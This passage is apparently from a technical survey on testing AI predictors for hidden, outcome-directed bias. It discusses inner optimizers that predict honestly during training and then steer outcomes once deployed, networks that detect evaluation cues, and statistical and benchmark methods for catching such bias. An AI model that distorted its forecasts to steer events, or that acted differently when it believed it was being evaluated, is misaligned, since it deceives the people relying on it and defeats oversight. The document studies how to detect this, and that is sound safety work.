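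Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound applies however the errors arise. An inner optimizer has to produce a particular pattern of errors to sustain a harmful plan, so R_shell already includes it among the dangerous predictors. Consequence-invariant training also gives no signal that selects for such an optimizer. Even if the network's answers changed which data people collected later, its loss would not fall, because the current training run does not use those data.

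Counting inner optimizers in R_shell is legitimate, but it is then harder to argue that R_shell is small. The geometric argument relies on coordinated patterns being rare among all patterns of answers. But training adjusts a network's weights, and if a modest number of weights can encode a goal and a way of pursuing it, coordinated patterns could be far more common among networks than among lists of answers.

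Forum users had earlier debated whether prediction training would remove such a network, in the comments under *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*. A consequentialist here is a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. The post argues that the best predictor of very hard data is likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are general problem-solvers and hard prediction tasks favour generality.

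A commenter objected that engineers fit predictors to past observations and then extrapolate. An engineer could in principle train a network on data that its own answers had influenced, which would reward it for making the world easier to predict. But ordinary training compares networks on the same data, so none of them gains by influencing the data. If part of a network made a worse prediction now to set up better ones later, the error would raise the loss, and training would weaken that part. The author answered that the post already assumed fixed data, and that an inner optimizer would predict honestly during training, at first because it could not yet do anything else and later to deceive, so training would have no error to correct.

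The commenter thought this far too specific. By the same reasoning, training would not penalise a network that predicts well until deployment and then only returns error messages, yet nobody expects to get one. The commenter added that training improves a network gradually. At first the network would be imperfect at recognising whether it was in training, so it would sometimes try to steer during training, and the resulting errors would be corrected. Learning not to steer at all would also be simpler than learning to steer only when it is safe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a similar reason for hope: prediction is a simple objective, so a network trained to predict is more likely to end up pursuing its training objective than a network trained for most other objectives.

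The two sides agree that training corrects the errors it encounters, but they disagree about errors that appear only afterwards. A network could return the exact posterior for every patch dated before the end of training but a probability 0.05 too low for A's later patches. It would have the same training loss as an unbiased network, so the loss would neither favor nor penalize the bias. How often training produces such networks depends on how common they are among the networks it can easily reach. The commenter's point about gradual improvement is a good reason to expect few of them, but it is informal and doesn't provide a value for C_bad.

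Removing the cues that distinguish training from deployment would help. If an engineer trained the network only on simulated worlds, and later questions came from the same distribution, the network could not tell the two apart. But a predictor for real questions has to learn from real text, which contains many dates that can serve as such cues.

### Searching for dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues propose a test that could refute their assumption that R_shell is small. Researchers would initialize many networks at random and train many others independently, to see which loss bands each group falls into. They would then search narrow bands for dangerous predictors, especially the bands where trained networks concentrate. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the assumption.

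Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such probes can refute the claim but cannot confirm it on their own. Even if researchers could draw 1,000 networks fairly from a band and found none dangerous, the true fraction could still be 0.3%, because a sample of that size would contain no dangerous networks about 5% of the time. No feasible sample could confirm a fraction as small as 10^−90.

Drawing a fair sample is difficult because random networks almost never fall in the low-loss bands that trained networks occupy. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level, with the loss in place of the energy. They also mention stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of training that adds random noise to every step and so explores many sets of weights instead of settling on one. Searching deliberately for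 dangerous predictors is easier, but an engineer can always train a network to be dangerous, so finding a few would show that they exist in a band without showing what fraction of the band they make up.

They suggest a different check for the enrichment from training. Among networks with the same loss, researchers could test whether anything that influences the training updates, such as the gradients or the curvature of the loss, predicts which networks are dangerous. If it does, training could be concentrating on the dangerous networks by accident. Adding noise to training might reduce this concentration, though nobody has yet tested the effect on C_bad. Since real catastrophes are unsuitable for experiments, the check would need a harmless stand-in, such as networks whose errors favour supplier A. To identify those networks, researchers would need the posterior for each patch or a good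 substitute.

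## What to compare the estimates with

Because the exact posterior is seldom available, a tester usually has to compare the estimates with a substitute. The measured error is then the predictor's true error minus the substitute's own error. The directional bias b behaves in the same way:

measured b = predictor's b − reference's b

Suppose a predictor shifts its estimates by 0.03 in A's favour, and the company compares them with the judgments of engineers who have the same bias. The measured b is 0, so the bias stays hidden. If the predictor is unbiased and only the engineers favour A, the measured b is −0.03, and the predictor seems to favour B. Checking more patches would not help in either case, because it reduces only the random errors.

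| Reference | What it measures | Random variation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior on a constructed problem | What the evidence implies | None | The problem may lack real stakes |
| Outcome of the event | What happened | 0.40 for one event with a 20% chance | Leaks, missing outcomes, and answers that change the event |
| Market price | Traders' combined judgment | Small in busy markets | Markets have biases, and the predictor may have seen the price |
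| Median of several experts | Informed human judgment | About 0.04 for eight experts whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.10 | Forecasts are few and often old |
| Average of other trained predictors | What similar systems agree on | Falls as predictors are added, down to their shared errors | Hides shared errors |
| Answers to linked questions | Whether the answers fit together | The predictor's own variation between runs | Misses consistent distortions |

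### Exact posteriors on constructed problems

The automated checker example in the first section is a constructed problem, so the tester can calculate every error exactly. The question must also state the prior. Otherwise, a predictor that assumed only 10% of patches were faulty would correctly calculate 0.31 after a warning instead of 0.50, and the tester would count the difference as an error of −0.19.

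The Scientist AI is trained to match this same reference. If the data are poor, a network that returned the exact posterior could still look biased when compared with real outcomes.

The main drawback of constructed problems is that they are small and artificial. A puzzle about coloured balls has no supplier to favour, so a network that distorts its answers only when they affect money or power would pass. A tester can add stakes to the puzzle, as the two-urn experiment does, but the network may still answer as it would in an exercise. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. A clean result on constructed problems is therefore good evidence that the network can calculate the posterior, but weaker evidence that it will report the posterior when the answer has real consequences.

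### Events that later resolve

Real outcomes do not depend on anyone's judgment, so they can't share a predictor's bias as an expert can. But they are very noisy. If a patch has a 20% chance of a fault, the outcome is either 1 (faulty) or 0 (sound), with a standard deviation of 0.40, which is forty times a bias of 0.01. A test against outcomes therefore needs many events to detect a bias that small.

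Missing outcomes can also make random error look like outcome-directed distortion. Suppose every patch has a posterior of 0.20, the estimates are 0.15 or 0.25 at random, and the company releases only patches with estimates below 0.18. If it discovers faults only in released patches, every patch with a known outcome has an estimate of 0.15, but 20% of them are faulty. The average error for these patches is −0.05, as if the estimates were skewed towards release. To avoid this, the company could inspect a random sample of all patches, including those it sent back.

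Sometimes the answer changes the event. If the company asks whether a patch will cause an outage, a high estimate leads it to reject the patch, so no outage occurs. The right reference is the chance of an outage given that the company receives this answer. Bengio and colleagues handle such cases by looking for an estimate that remains correct once the system releases it. But several estimates can meet this condition, as in their random-walk example, and comparing the released estimate with outcomes then cannot show whether the system chose it to steer events.

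For language models, past events would supply thousands of outcomes at once, but those outcomes may already be available to the model. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, measured how much web searches reveal about outcomes. Starting on 14 September 2026, they recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events. After the questions settled, they repeated the searches for 60 of them and used the services' date filters to exclude later pages. The filtered results from one service, Exa, still made the outcome almost explicit for 92% of the questions.

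Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 when it forecast from search results that another service, Tavily, had returned before the event. The score improved to 0.137 when it used filtered results that Tavily returned after the event. Leaked information like this pulls estimates toward the outcomes, so it can make a biased predictor look accurate and unbiased. Using questions that are still open when the predictor answers avoids the problem, but requires waiting for the outcomes.

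### Market prices

A market price gives the tester a number between 0 and 1 straight away, with far less noise than a single outcome. Prices are also hard to beat. In Tao and colleagues' test, the market had a Brier score of 0.176 at the last forecast before each event, against 0.208 to 0.244 for five language models. The models nearly matched the market on standard sports bets. Most of the gap came from subjects such as album sales and awards, where the models often lacked useful public information.

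Dominus (2026) reached a similar result in *The Copier Line* using ForecastBench, a public benchmark on which people and AI systems forecast real events. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after correction for the 527 tests.

But market prices have biases too. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes for 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, political events priced at 0.75 happened about 89% of the time, while weather events at the same price happened about 69% of the time. Political prices were too close to one half, and weather prices shortly before the event were too extreme.

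This is enough to make an unbiased predictor look biased. Suppose a predictor correctly gives 0.89 for political questions and 0.69 for weather questions when the market price is 0.75 for both. Measured against the market, its errors are +0.14 and −0.06. If a high answer serves the named outcome on the political questions and a low answer serves it on the weather questions, then a + b = 0.14 and a − b = −0.06. The measured b is therefore 0.10, all of it due to errors in the market prices.

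A tester could correct the prices first, but the correction is uncertain too. Le estimates that about half of the variation in calibration across subjects, time horizons and trade sizes is estimation noise. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that even the direction of a correction can depend on how the tester groups the contracts. In their study of 588 million trades on Polymarket, purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when every contract counted equally, which suggests that unlikely outcomes were overpriced. The same purchases gained 4.1% when they grouped related contracts by event and gave each event equal weight.

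The predictor may also have seen the price. ForecastBench includes a market price in its prompts, and Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market. A good independent forecaster would also end up near the market, so this does not prove copying. But if a predictor does start from the price, any bias it took from the market cancels out when its forecast is compared with the price, and the comparison shows only what the predictor added.

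### Expert forecasts

Experts can answer questions for which no market exists. The strongest evidence concerns superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. On 57 resolved market questions in ForecastBench, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. Dominus found this lead significant on its own (p = 0.017), but not after correcting for 527 tests. The superforecasters had also seen the market price, so their forecasts were not fully independent of it.

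Estimates from specialists are not necessarily a better reference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate.

AI systems have since caught up with the human reference. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outperformed bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, significantly in three. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That comparison uses human forecasts from 2024 and a statistical adjustment for the different questions. The adjustment grows less reliable over time,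 and the institute planned a new round for autumn 2026.

If experts and the predictor are about equally accurate, a difference between them could come from an error by either. The expert median is also noisy. *AIA Forecaster* notes that the superforecaster survey had an average of eight responses per question, and sometimes only three. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, the median of eight has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the median of three about 0.07.

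### The average of independently trained predictors

A company could train ten networks and compare each one's estimates with the average of the other nine. This works well for finding errors that only one network makes. In the earlier example, a manager picked the network that released the most patches from A, and its low estimates for A would stand out from those of the nine rejected networks.

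Averaging does not remove errors that all the networks share. If the errors of each pair of networks have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four networks leaves 62.5% of a single network's error variance, and adding more networks cannot reduce this below 50%. Averaging also leaves any bias common to all the networks unchanged.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, measured how much language models agree in their errors by giving six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without search results. The average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.42 on events before the end of 2024, which the Claude models could have read about in training, and 0.62 on events after mid-2025. These correlations overstate how much the models share errors in estimating the posterior, because a surprising outcome increases every model's squared error even if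 all of them returned the exact posterior. But Li and colleagues also found that the Claude models gave increasingly similar, hedged answers on the later events.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaging ten runs of one forecaster improved its Brier score by 6.6%, so part of each run's error was random. Tao and colleagues averaged the estimates of four models from different developers, and the average was no better than the best single model. An average of models is thus a reasonable reference for finding an unusual network, but a poor one for finding a bias that shared training data or methods could have produced.

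### Answers to linked questions

The last kind of reference is the rules of probability, which can be applied without outside information. If a predictor gives a patch a 0.20 chance of being faulty, it should give the same patch a 0.80 chance of being sound. An event can't be less likely than a narrower version of itself, and the chances of all possible outcomes must add up to 1.

Current systems often violate these rules. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tested a forecaster that combines web search with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The forecaster's estimates for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 0.2 more or less than 1.

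*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures more complicated violations by how much a hypothetical bettor could be sure of gaining against the forecasts. Suppose a predictor returns 0.5 for "the patch is faulty", 0.5 for "it causes an outage, given that it is faulty" and 0.4 for "it is faulty and causes an outage". Given the first two estimates, the third should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The bettor replaces the three estimates with a consistent set, here about 0.55, 0.59 and 0.32. The new set's combined logarithmic score is better by 0.026 whatever happens, so the size of the violation is 0.026. The violation shows that at least one of the three estimates is wrong, but not which.

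Consistent answers can also be inaccurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* used a language model with no further training to revise forecasts. The revisions removed every measured consistency violation but made the Brier score 4% worse.

### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, used linked questions to look for a directional bias in language models without any reference probability. They wrote 60 short scenarios about studies, business, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a student has attended most classes before an exam but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the chance that the student passes, from 0 to 100, and in a separate query the chance that the student does not pass. The score is

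score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Cho and Koshiyama average it over the scenarios and call a model optimistic if the result is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

All 16 models, from eight developers, had scores significantly different from zero. Fourteen were positive, up to +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. The only negative scores were −5.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scores are fairly stable properties of the models. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, the standard deviation was 7.2 points between models in the same language and 1.5 points between languages for the same model.

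These results also show the problem with using other models as a reference. The 16 scores average about +7.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1, but it would seem to have a negative bias if measured against that average.

As a control, Cho and Koshiyama wrote 15 items that stated the relevant rate or made it easy to calculate, such as one saying that a graduate programme accepts 25% of applicants. The offset was 0.00 for all models. They conclude that the bias appears only when a model has to construct a probability rather than take it from the item. This supports the worry about constructed problems, because a tester who used only items like these would have found no bias in any of the models.

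They also compared 11 pairs of open models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a chat version, which the developer made by training the base model further.

| Model family | Pairs | Base score | Chat score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −12.4 to +16.1 | −21.4 to +9.0 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | −33.7 to +1.9 | +7.3 to +21.9 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 1 | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
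| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

The score fell in every Qwen pair and rose in every Llama pair, so the further training clearly affects it, but the direction differs between developers. Some of the base scores are uncertain because the two larger Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11% of the time. Gemma and Mistral also have just one pair each.

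### Whether the score measures optimism

The score adds the two estimates, so swapping them leaves it unchanged. Answers of 20 for success and 72 for failure score −8, the same as 72 for success and 20 for failure. GPT-5.4 gave the second pair of answers in the exam scenario, and Cho and Koshiyama describe that response as pessimistic even though it put the student's chance of passing at 72%.

If the named outcome is that success looks more likely, the success question has the label +1 and the failure question has −1 in the error formula from the second section. The score is then twice the common error a. The directional bias b is half the difference between the two errors, so calculating it requires the true chance of success. The table shows four possible pairs of answers when that chance is 50%.

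| P(success) | P(failure) | Score | Common error a | Shift toward success b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | +20 | +10 | 0 |
| 72 | 20 | −8 | −4 | +26 |
| 20 | 72 | −8 | −4 | −26 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | +20 |

A positive score therefore means that a model's estimates for the two outcomes add up to more than 100 (overclaiming), and a negative score means that they add up to less (underclaiming). A model that tends to give high numbers for any question would have a positive score even if it didn't favour success.

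Cho and Koshiyama partly address this by reporting the average answer to each question for six models, as a distance from 50. Adding 50 back gives these averages:

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Score | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
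| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Cho and Koshiyama classify GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Pro 3.1 as optimistic, although on average these models gave failure a higher probability than success. They also include GPT-5.4-mini among the fourteen optimistic models, while acknowledging that it inflates both estimates and is not directionally optimistic.

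Comparing the two averages with 50 does not show which side a model favours, because the scenarios are invented and neither the main results nor the appendices give a true rate of success. GPT-5.4's answers would be shifted about 4 points toward success if the true average were 45%, but about 6 points toward failure if it were 55%. The comparison of base and chat models reports only the combined scores, so it shows that further training changes overclaiming, but not whether it makes models more hopeful.

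The averages do allow a comparison between models. All six answered the same scenarios, so subtracting one model's b from another's cancels the unknown true rate. Flash 3 leans about 5 points further toward success than Pro 3.1. Sonnet 4.6, which has the lowest score, leans slightly less toward failure than Haiku 4.5 and Pro 3.1. These comparisons are approximate because Cho and Koshiyama exclude answers of exactly 50, and the models gave that answer at different rates.

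In the 70/30 case, the answers are perfectly consistent, so checking complementary questions can't detect the 20-point shift toward success. This limitation could matter more as forecasters become more consistent. The best method in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* removed 82% to 90% of the measured inconsistency, depending on the rule. Any bias that remains in forecasters trained this way is more likely to be consistent, and finding it requires a reference from outside the predictor or an experiment that changes which answer serves the outcome.

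## Statistical tests for a bias toward an outcome

The simplest tests start with an outcome that the investigator names in advance. Suppose the outcome is again that the company releases A's patches instead of B's. The company picked eight jobs for which both suppliers sent a patch, and the two patches for each job use the same programming language and have exact posteriors that are about equal. This matching removes several causes of bias unrelated to the outcome, because hedging toward 0.5 or an unfamiliar language now affects both patches about equally. The table gives the errors in hundredths, so −8 means the estimate was 0.08 below the posterior.

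| Job | Error on A's patch | Error on B's patch | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | −2 | +6 |
| 2 | −2 | +1 | +3 |
| 3 | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| 4 | −6 | +4 | +10 |
| 5 | −9 | −4 | +5 |
| 6 | +4 | +2 | −2 |
| 7 | −2 | +5 | +7 |
| 8 | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Mean | −3 | +1 | +4 |

A low estimate for A's patch or a high estimate for B's helps A, so a positive number in the last column favours A.

### Regression on the direction label

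A regression fits the line e = a + b·s to the errors by choosing the a and b that minimize the sum of squared residuals. As before, b is half the difference between the two group means. Here b = (0.01 + 0.03)/2 = 0.02 and a = −0.01.

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.04, so their mean has a standard error of 0.04/√8 = 0.014, and the standard error of b is half that, 0.007. This gives a 95% confidence interval for b of 0.003 to 0.037 and a p-value of 0.025. A regression that ignored the pairing of the sixteen errors would give the same b but a p-value of about 0.06, because it would not remove the variation shared by the two estimates for each job. On jobs 1 and 5, for example, both estimates were too low.

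If the company cannot find matched pairs, it can add the posterior to the regression as a second explanatory variable. A predictor that hedges makes errors proportional to 0.5 minus the posterior, so the new term accounts for them and b falls to zero. This works only if the posteriors vary among each supplier's patches. If every patch from A has a posterior of 0.30 and every patch from B has 0.10, the regression cannot separate the effect of the supplier from the effect of the risk.

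### The sign test and the shuffle

The p-value of 0.025 assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, and eight pairs are too few to check this. The sign test avoids the assumption by counting only the direction of each difference. Six of the eight differences favour A, and eight fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly 29% of the time. Even seven out of eight would give a p-value of 0.07. The sign test is weak here because it ignores the sizes of the differences, and the two that don't favour A are the smallest.

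A permutation test takes the sizes of the differences into account. Its null hypothesis is that the supplier makes no difference, so the two errors in each pair could equally well have been swapped. Swapping them reverses the sign of their difference. Eight pairs allow 2^8 = 256 combinations of swaps, all equally likely under the null hypothesis, which together give the null distribution.

The observed differences add up to +32. If all eight were positive, they would add up to 38, and making one negative lowers the total by twice its size. For the total to be at least 32, the sizes of the negative differences must therefore add up to 3 or less. The sizes are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10, so only five combinations qualify: no negatives, 1 alone, 2 alone, 3 alone, or 1 and 2 together. Another five give a total of −32 or less, so the p-value is 10/256 = 0.039. With more pairs, a computer would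 draw several thousand random combinations instead of listing them all.

The shuffle must match how the data arose. If the computer assigned the sixteen errors to the two suppliers at random, regardless of job, the differences between easy and hard jobs would widen the null distribution and the company would lose the benefit of matching. Ignoring clusters, by contrast, causes false alarms. Suppose jobs 1 to 4 belong to one project, jobs 5 to 8 belong to another, and the four differences within each project move together. The company then has two independent observations instead of eight, and the shuffle should swap each project as a block. That leaves only four combinations, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 0.5. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six independent blocks. Several rewordings of one question also form a cluster.

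Even a correct shuffle tests only whether b is zero, so it cannot distinguish an outcome-directed distortion from the effect of praise for A's code in the training text.

### Signed and unsigned measures

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, used similar methods to study 24 language models. They measured refusals instead of probabilities. Their requests ask for help with gaining power or taking it from someone, and each exists in versions that differ only in the nationalities involved, the language, or whether the user is an AI agent. For two versions, their index takes the requests that a model refuses in one version only:

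index = (refused only in the first version − refused only in the second) / (refused in exactly one version)

The index runs from −1 to +1. In comparisons between AI agents and ordinary users, it averaged between 0.42 and 0.53, depending on the type of request, so most of the changed verdicts went against the agent. It was also 0.19 on control requests that don't shift anyone's power, so part of this bias is unrelated to power.

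A signed index can average zero across models even if every model is biased, because opposite biases cancel. Taking the absolute value prevents this, but random changes then make the average positive even when no model is biased. If a model changes its verdict on four requests and each change is equally likely to go in either direction, the absolute index averages 0.375. With 100 changed verdicts, it still averages 0.08.

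Martorell and colleagues therefore subtract the value expected by chance. When they swapped the US and China sides in power-shifting requests, the remaining bias averaged 0.14, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.19. As a check, they also swapped pairs of neutral countries, where the choice of sides is arbitrary and the result should be zero, and got −0.004.

Martorell and colleagues had eight languages to compare rather than a single pair, so they used the range between the most and the least refused language. Even without bias, this range would be positive, because some language always comes out highest by chance. If a company compared eight unbiased suppliers and each average error had a standard error of 0.01, the expected range would be about 0.028. To find the chance level, they shuffled each model's eight verdicts on a request among the eight languages. This preserves how often the model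 refuses that request but breaks any link with the language. The odds ratio between the most and the least refused language was 1.5 to 2.0 times its shuffled value.

Refusal rates averaged over all models differed by at most 5 percentage points between languages, because the languages with the most refusals varied widely from model to model. A test of the average alone would have missed most of the bias in individual models. An unsigned result shows only that a model treats the versions differently. Finding out whom the difference helps takes a signed measure.

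### Testing economic forecasters for a motive

Economists have long asked whether biased forecasts come from poor judgment or from incentives. Their standard check is the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, from 1969, which fits the line

outcome = c + d × forecast

and tests whether c = 0 and d = 1. A predictor that moves every estimate a tenth of the way toward one half would have c = −0.06 and d = 1.11.

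*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) applied this test to 108 participants in a US survey, each with at least 20 quarterly forecasts of output growth. Ninety of them underpredicted growth on average, and the test rejected unbiasedness for 29 at the 5% level, compared with about five expected by chance. A forecaster who loses more from predicting too much growth than too little has a good reason to aim low, so such results are not necessarily evidence of irrationality, as earlier studies had taken them to be.

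Their remedy comes from an earlier paper, *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (2002), which estimates what incentives would make the observed forecasts rational. It weights squared errors by α when the forecast is too low and by 1 − α when it is too high. The best forecast under this loss makes the weighted totals of the too-low and too-high errors equal, so α is the share of the total absolute error that comes from forecasts that were too high. If a forecaster's too-low forecasts miss by 60 points in total and the too-high ones by 40, then α = 0.4, and the loss weights too-high forecasts 1.5 times as heavily as too-low ones.

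Any average bias is consistent with some value of α, so this calculation alone cannot test whether the forecaster is rational. The full test adds information that the forecaster had when making the forecast, such as the previous error. Each added variable gives another equation for α, and the test rejects rationality if no single value satisfies all of them.

Elliott and colleagues tried seven sets of such variables. When they required equal weights, the test rejected rationality at the 5% level for 19 to 56 of the 108 forecasters, depending on the set. When they let α vary, it rejected rationality for 7 forecasters with one set and 5 with another, about as many as chance would produce. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, so a modest incentive would be enough to explain the bias. They caution that the test has little power on such short records, so a forecaster who passes may still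 use information badly.

Another survey records each forecaster's employer. Tests at the 10% level rejected the hypothesis of rationality with equal weights for none of the six academics, one of the twelve industry forecasters and six of the fifteen bank forecasters. This pattern is consistent with an effect of incentives, but the groups are tiny.

A forecaster may want to avoid errors in one direction more than the other without preferring a particular outcome. A forecaster who worries more about predicting too high than too low lowers every forecast, which changes the common error a and leaves b at zero. To detect a preference for an outcome, the analyst needs a variable that records whom each error helps.

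### Political bias in IMF forecasts

Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008), in *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, studied the growth and inflation forecasts that the International Monetary Fund published each autumn for the following year, for up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. Because the United States is the Fund's largest shareholder, they expected its allies to receive flattering forecasts, especially before elections, when good economic news helps a government most.

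The study measured alliance by how often a country voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly, from 0 for never to 1 for always. It then regressed the forecast error (forecast minus outcome) on this score, on the nearness of an election, and on the product of the two. The product serves as a direction label because it indicates when a low inflation forecast would help a US ally. The regression also included the forecast itself, a separate constant for each country, and other possible influences such as debts to the Fund.

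Outside the rich countries, the average error in the inflation forecasts was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the errors varied with a country's voting score and whether an election was approaching. In one of the two main versions of the analysis, an approaching election raised the inflation forecast relative to the outcome by 5.2 percentage points for a country with a voting score of 0.10. For a country with a score of 0.95, it lowered the forecast by 5.3 points, though this second effect was not quite significant (p = 0.11). The other version, which used a different estimation method, showed the same pattern. It predicted that the Fund would overestimate Kenya's inflation in 2002 by 2.7 points, given a voting score of 0.21 and a coming election. The actual overestimate was 3.0 points.

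The evidence of bias in growth forecasts is weaker. Countries that voted with the United States received more optimistic forecasts in the full sample, but in one version of the analysis the effect reversed when Dreher and colleagues excluded countries with high credit risk.

They acknowledge that such a study cannot show whether anyone adjusted a forecast on purpose. Countries with fixed exchange rates also received inflation forecasts that were too low. The Fund may have wanted to avoid setting off a currency crisis, or its staff may have had too much faith in fixed exchange rates. The election result may also have an innocent explanation. If inflation tended to rise more after elections in allied countries than elsewhere, and the staff applied one average adjustment to every country, their forecasts would be too low for the allies and too high for the rest.

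### The identification problem

A measured b is the sum of two parts:

measured b = innocent part + outcome-directed part

The bias b is the sum of an innocent part and an outcome-directed part, and only the outcome-directed part would change if the answers served a different outcome. As long as the stakes stay fixed, the data determine only the sum. A b of 0.02 could be entirely innocent, entirely outcome-directed, or the result of an innocent 0.05 and an outcome-directed −0.03. Collecting more answers of the same kind makes the estimate of b more precise but doesn't separate the two parts.

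The two parts can also cancel. Elliott and colleagues calculated that a forecaster's mistakes as large as 3.5 standard errors could be virtually undetectable by the standard test if the incentives pushed far enough the other way. So a b near zero does not rule out an outcome-directed distortion either.

Economists address this by adding assumptions. The test for asymmetric loss assumes a particular family of loss functions. Patton and Timmermann instead leave the loss function unknown and make assumptions about how the data were generated. Assumptions about a neural network's incentives are hard to justify, but an experimenter can ask the network the same questions again with different stakes, which is rarely possible with forecasters such as the IMF.

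### Searching for an unknown outcome

Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor relative to a specified harm. Someone testing for a hidden goal may not know which harm or other outcome to specify. The company could list 200 candidate outcomes, such as more business for A, faster releases or more work for its own testers. It could then give every question a direction label for each outcome and estimate 200 values of b.

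Some of these estimates will look like evidence of bias by chance. If the predictor has no bias and each b has a standard error of 0.007, the largest of 200 independent estimates will typically have an absolute value of about 0.02, the same as the b in the matched pairs. About ten will have p-values below 0.05.

One solution is for the company to split the data, search the first half for the candidate with the largest b, and test only that candidate on the second half at the usual 5% level. Picking the largest b exaggerates the first estimate but not the second. Each cluster has to stay within one half, or a quirk of one project could appear in both and be mistaken for a confirmed bias. The drawbacks are that each step uses only half the data and that a real bias may not have the largest b in the first half, in which case it isn't tested.

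The company can instead use all the data and require stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of candidates, which gives 0.00025 for 200. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Martorell and colleagues used, is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests. It then counts as significant every result up to the last one that falls below its limit.

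Suppose ten candidates have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and six above 0.09. The first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the procedure accepts three results, while Bonferroni accepts one. In return, the company has to tolerate some false findings. If the tests are independent, these make up on average at most 5% of the findings it accepts.

Candidate outcomes often overlap, since a predictor that favours fast releases may also favour A. To account for this, the computer can shuffle the errors within matched groups while leaving every question's labels in place. It then recalculates all 200 values of b in units of their standard errors and records the largest. After several thousand repetitions, the company can see how large this maximum tends to be when no bias exists.

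All these methods can detect a bias only toward outcomes on the list. Adding outcomes to the list reduces statistical power, so detecting a bias of the same size takes more answers.

### Errors that are random relative to a class of tests

Computer scientists have a more general test for patterns that doesn't require singling out one outcome. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) imagine a medical board that checks a program's estimates of five-year survival. The board receives patient files, some with real outcomes and others with outcomes drawn at random from the program's own estimates. The program passes if the board cannot tell the two kinds of file apart.

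More exactly, the condition is defined for a fixed class of tests, each of which takes a case and its outcome and returns yes or no. The predictor satisfies the condition if, for every test in the class, the probability of a yes differs by at most ε between real and simulated outcomes. For the patch predictor, one test could return yes if the patch is from A and faulty. The difference in the probability of a yes is then A's share of all patches times the average error in the estimates for A's patches. If half the patches are from A and their estimates are 0.03 too low on average, the difference is 0.015, so the predictor fails the condition when ε = 0.01.

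For tests that use only cases and outcomes, Dwork and colleagues prove that the condition is essentially equivalent to multiaccuracy, which requires the average estimate to be right in every subgroup on a list. If the tests also use the estimates, the condition corresponds to multicalibration, which requires the predictor to be calibrated within every subgroup. If the questions labelled +1 form one subgroup and those labelled −1 another, and the average error in each is at most 0.01, then b is also at most 0.01.

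Dwork and colleagues also describe how to repair a predictor that fails. An auditor searches the class for a test that distinguishes real outcomes from simulated ones, and an algorithm adjusts the predictor to remove that difference. The two steps repeat until no test in the class succeeds. The repair works whatever caused the error, so it does not identify the cause.

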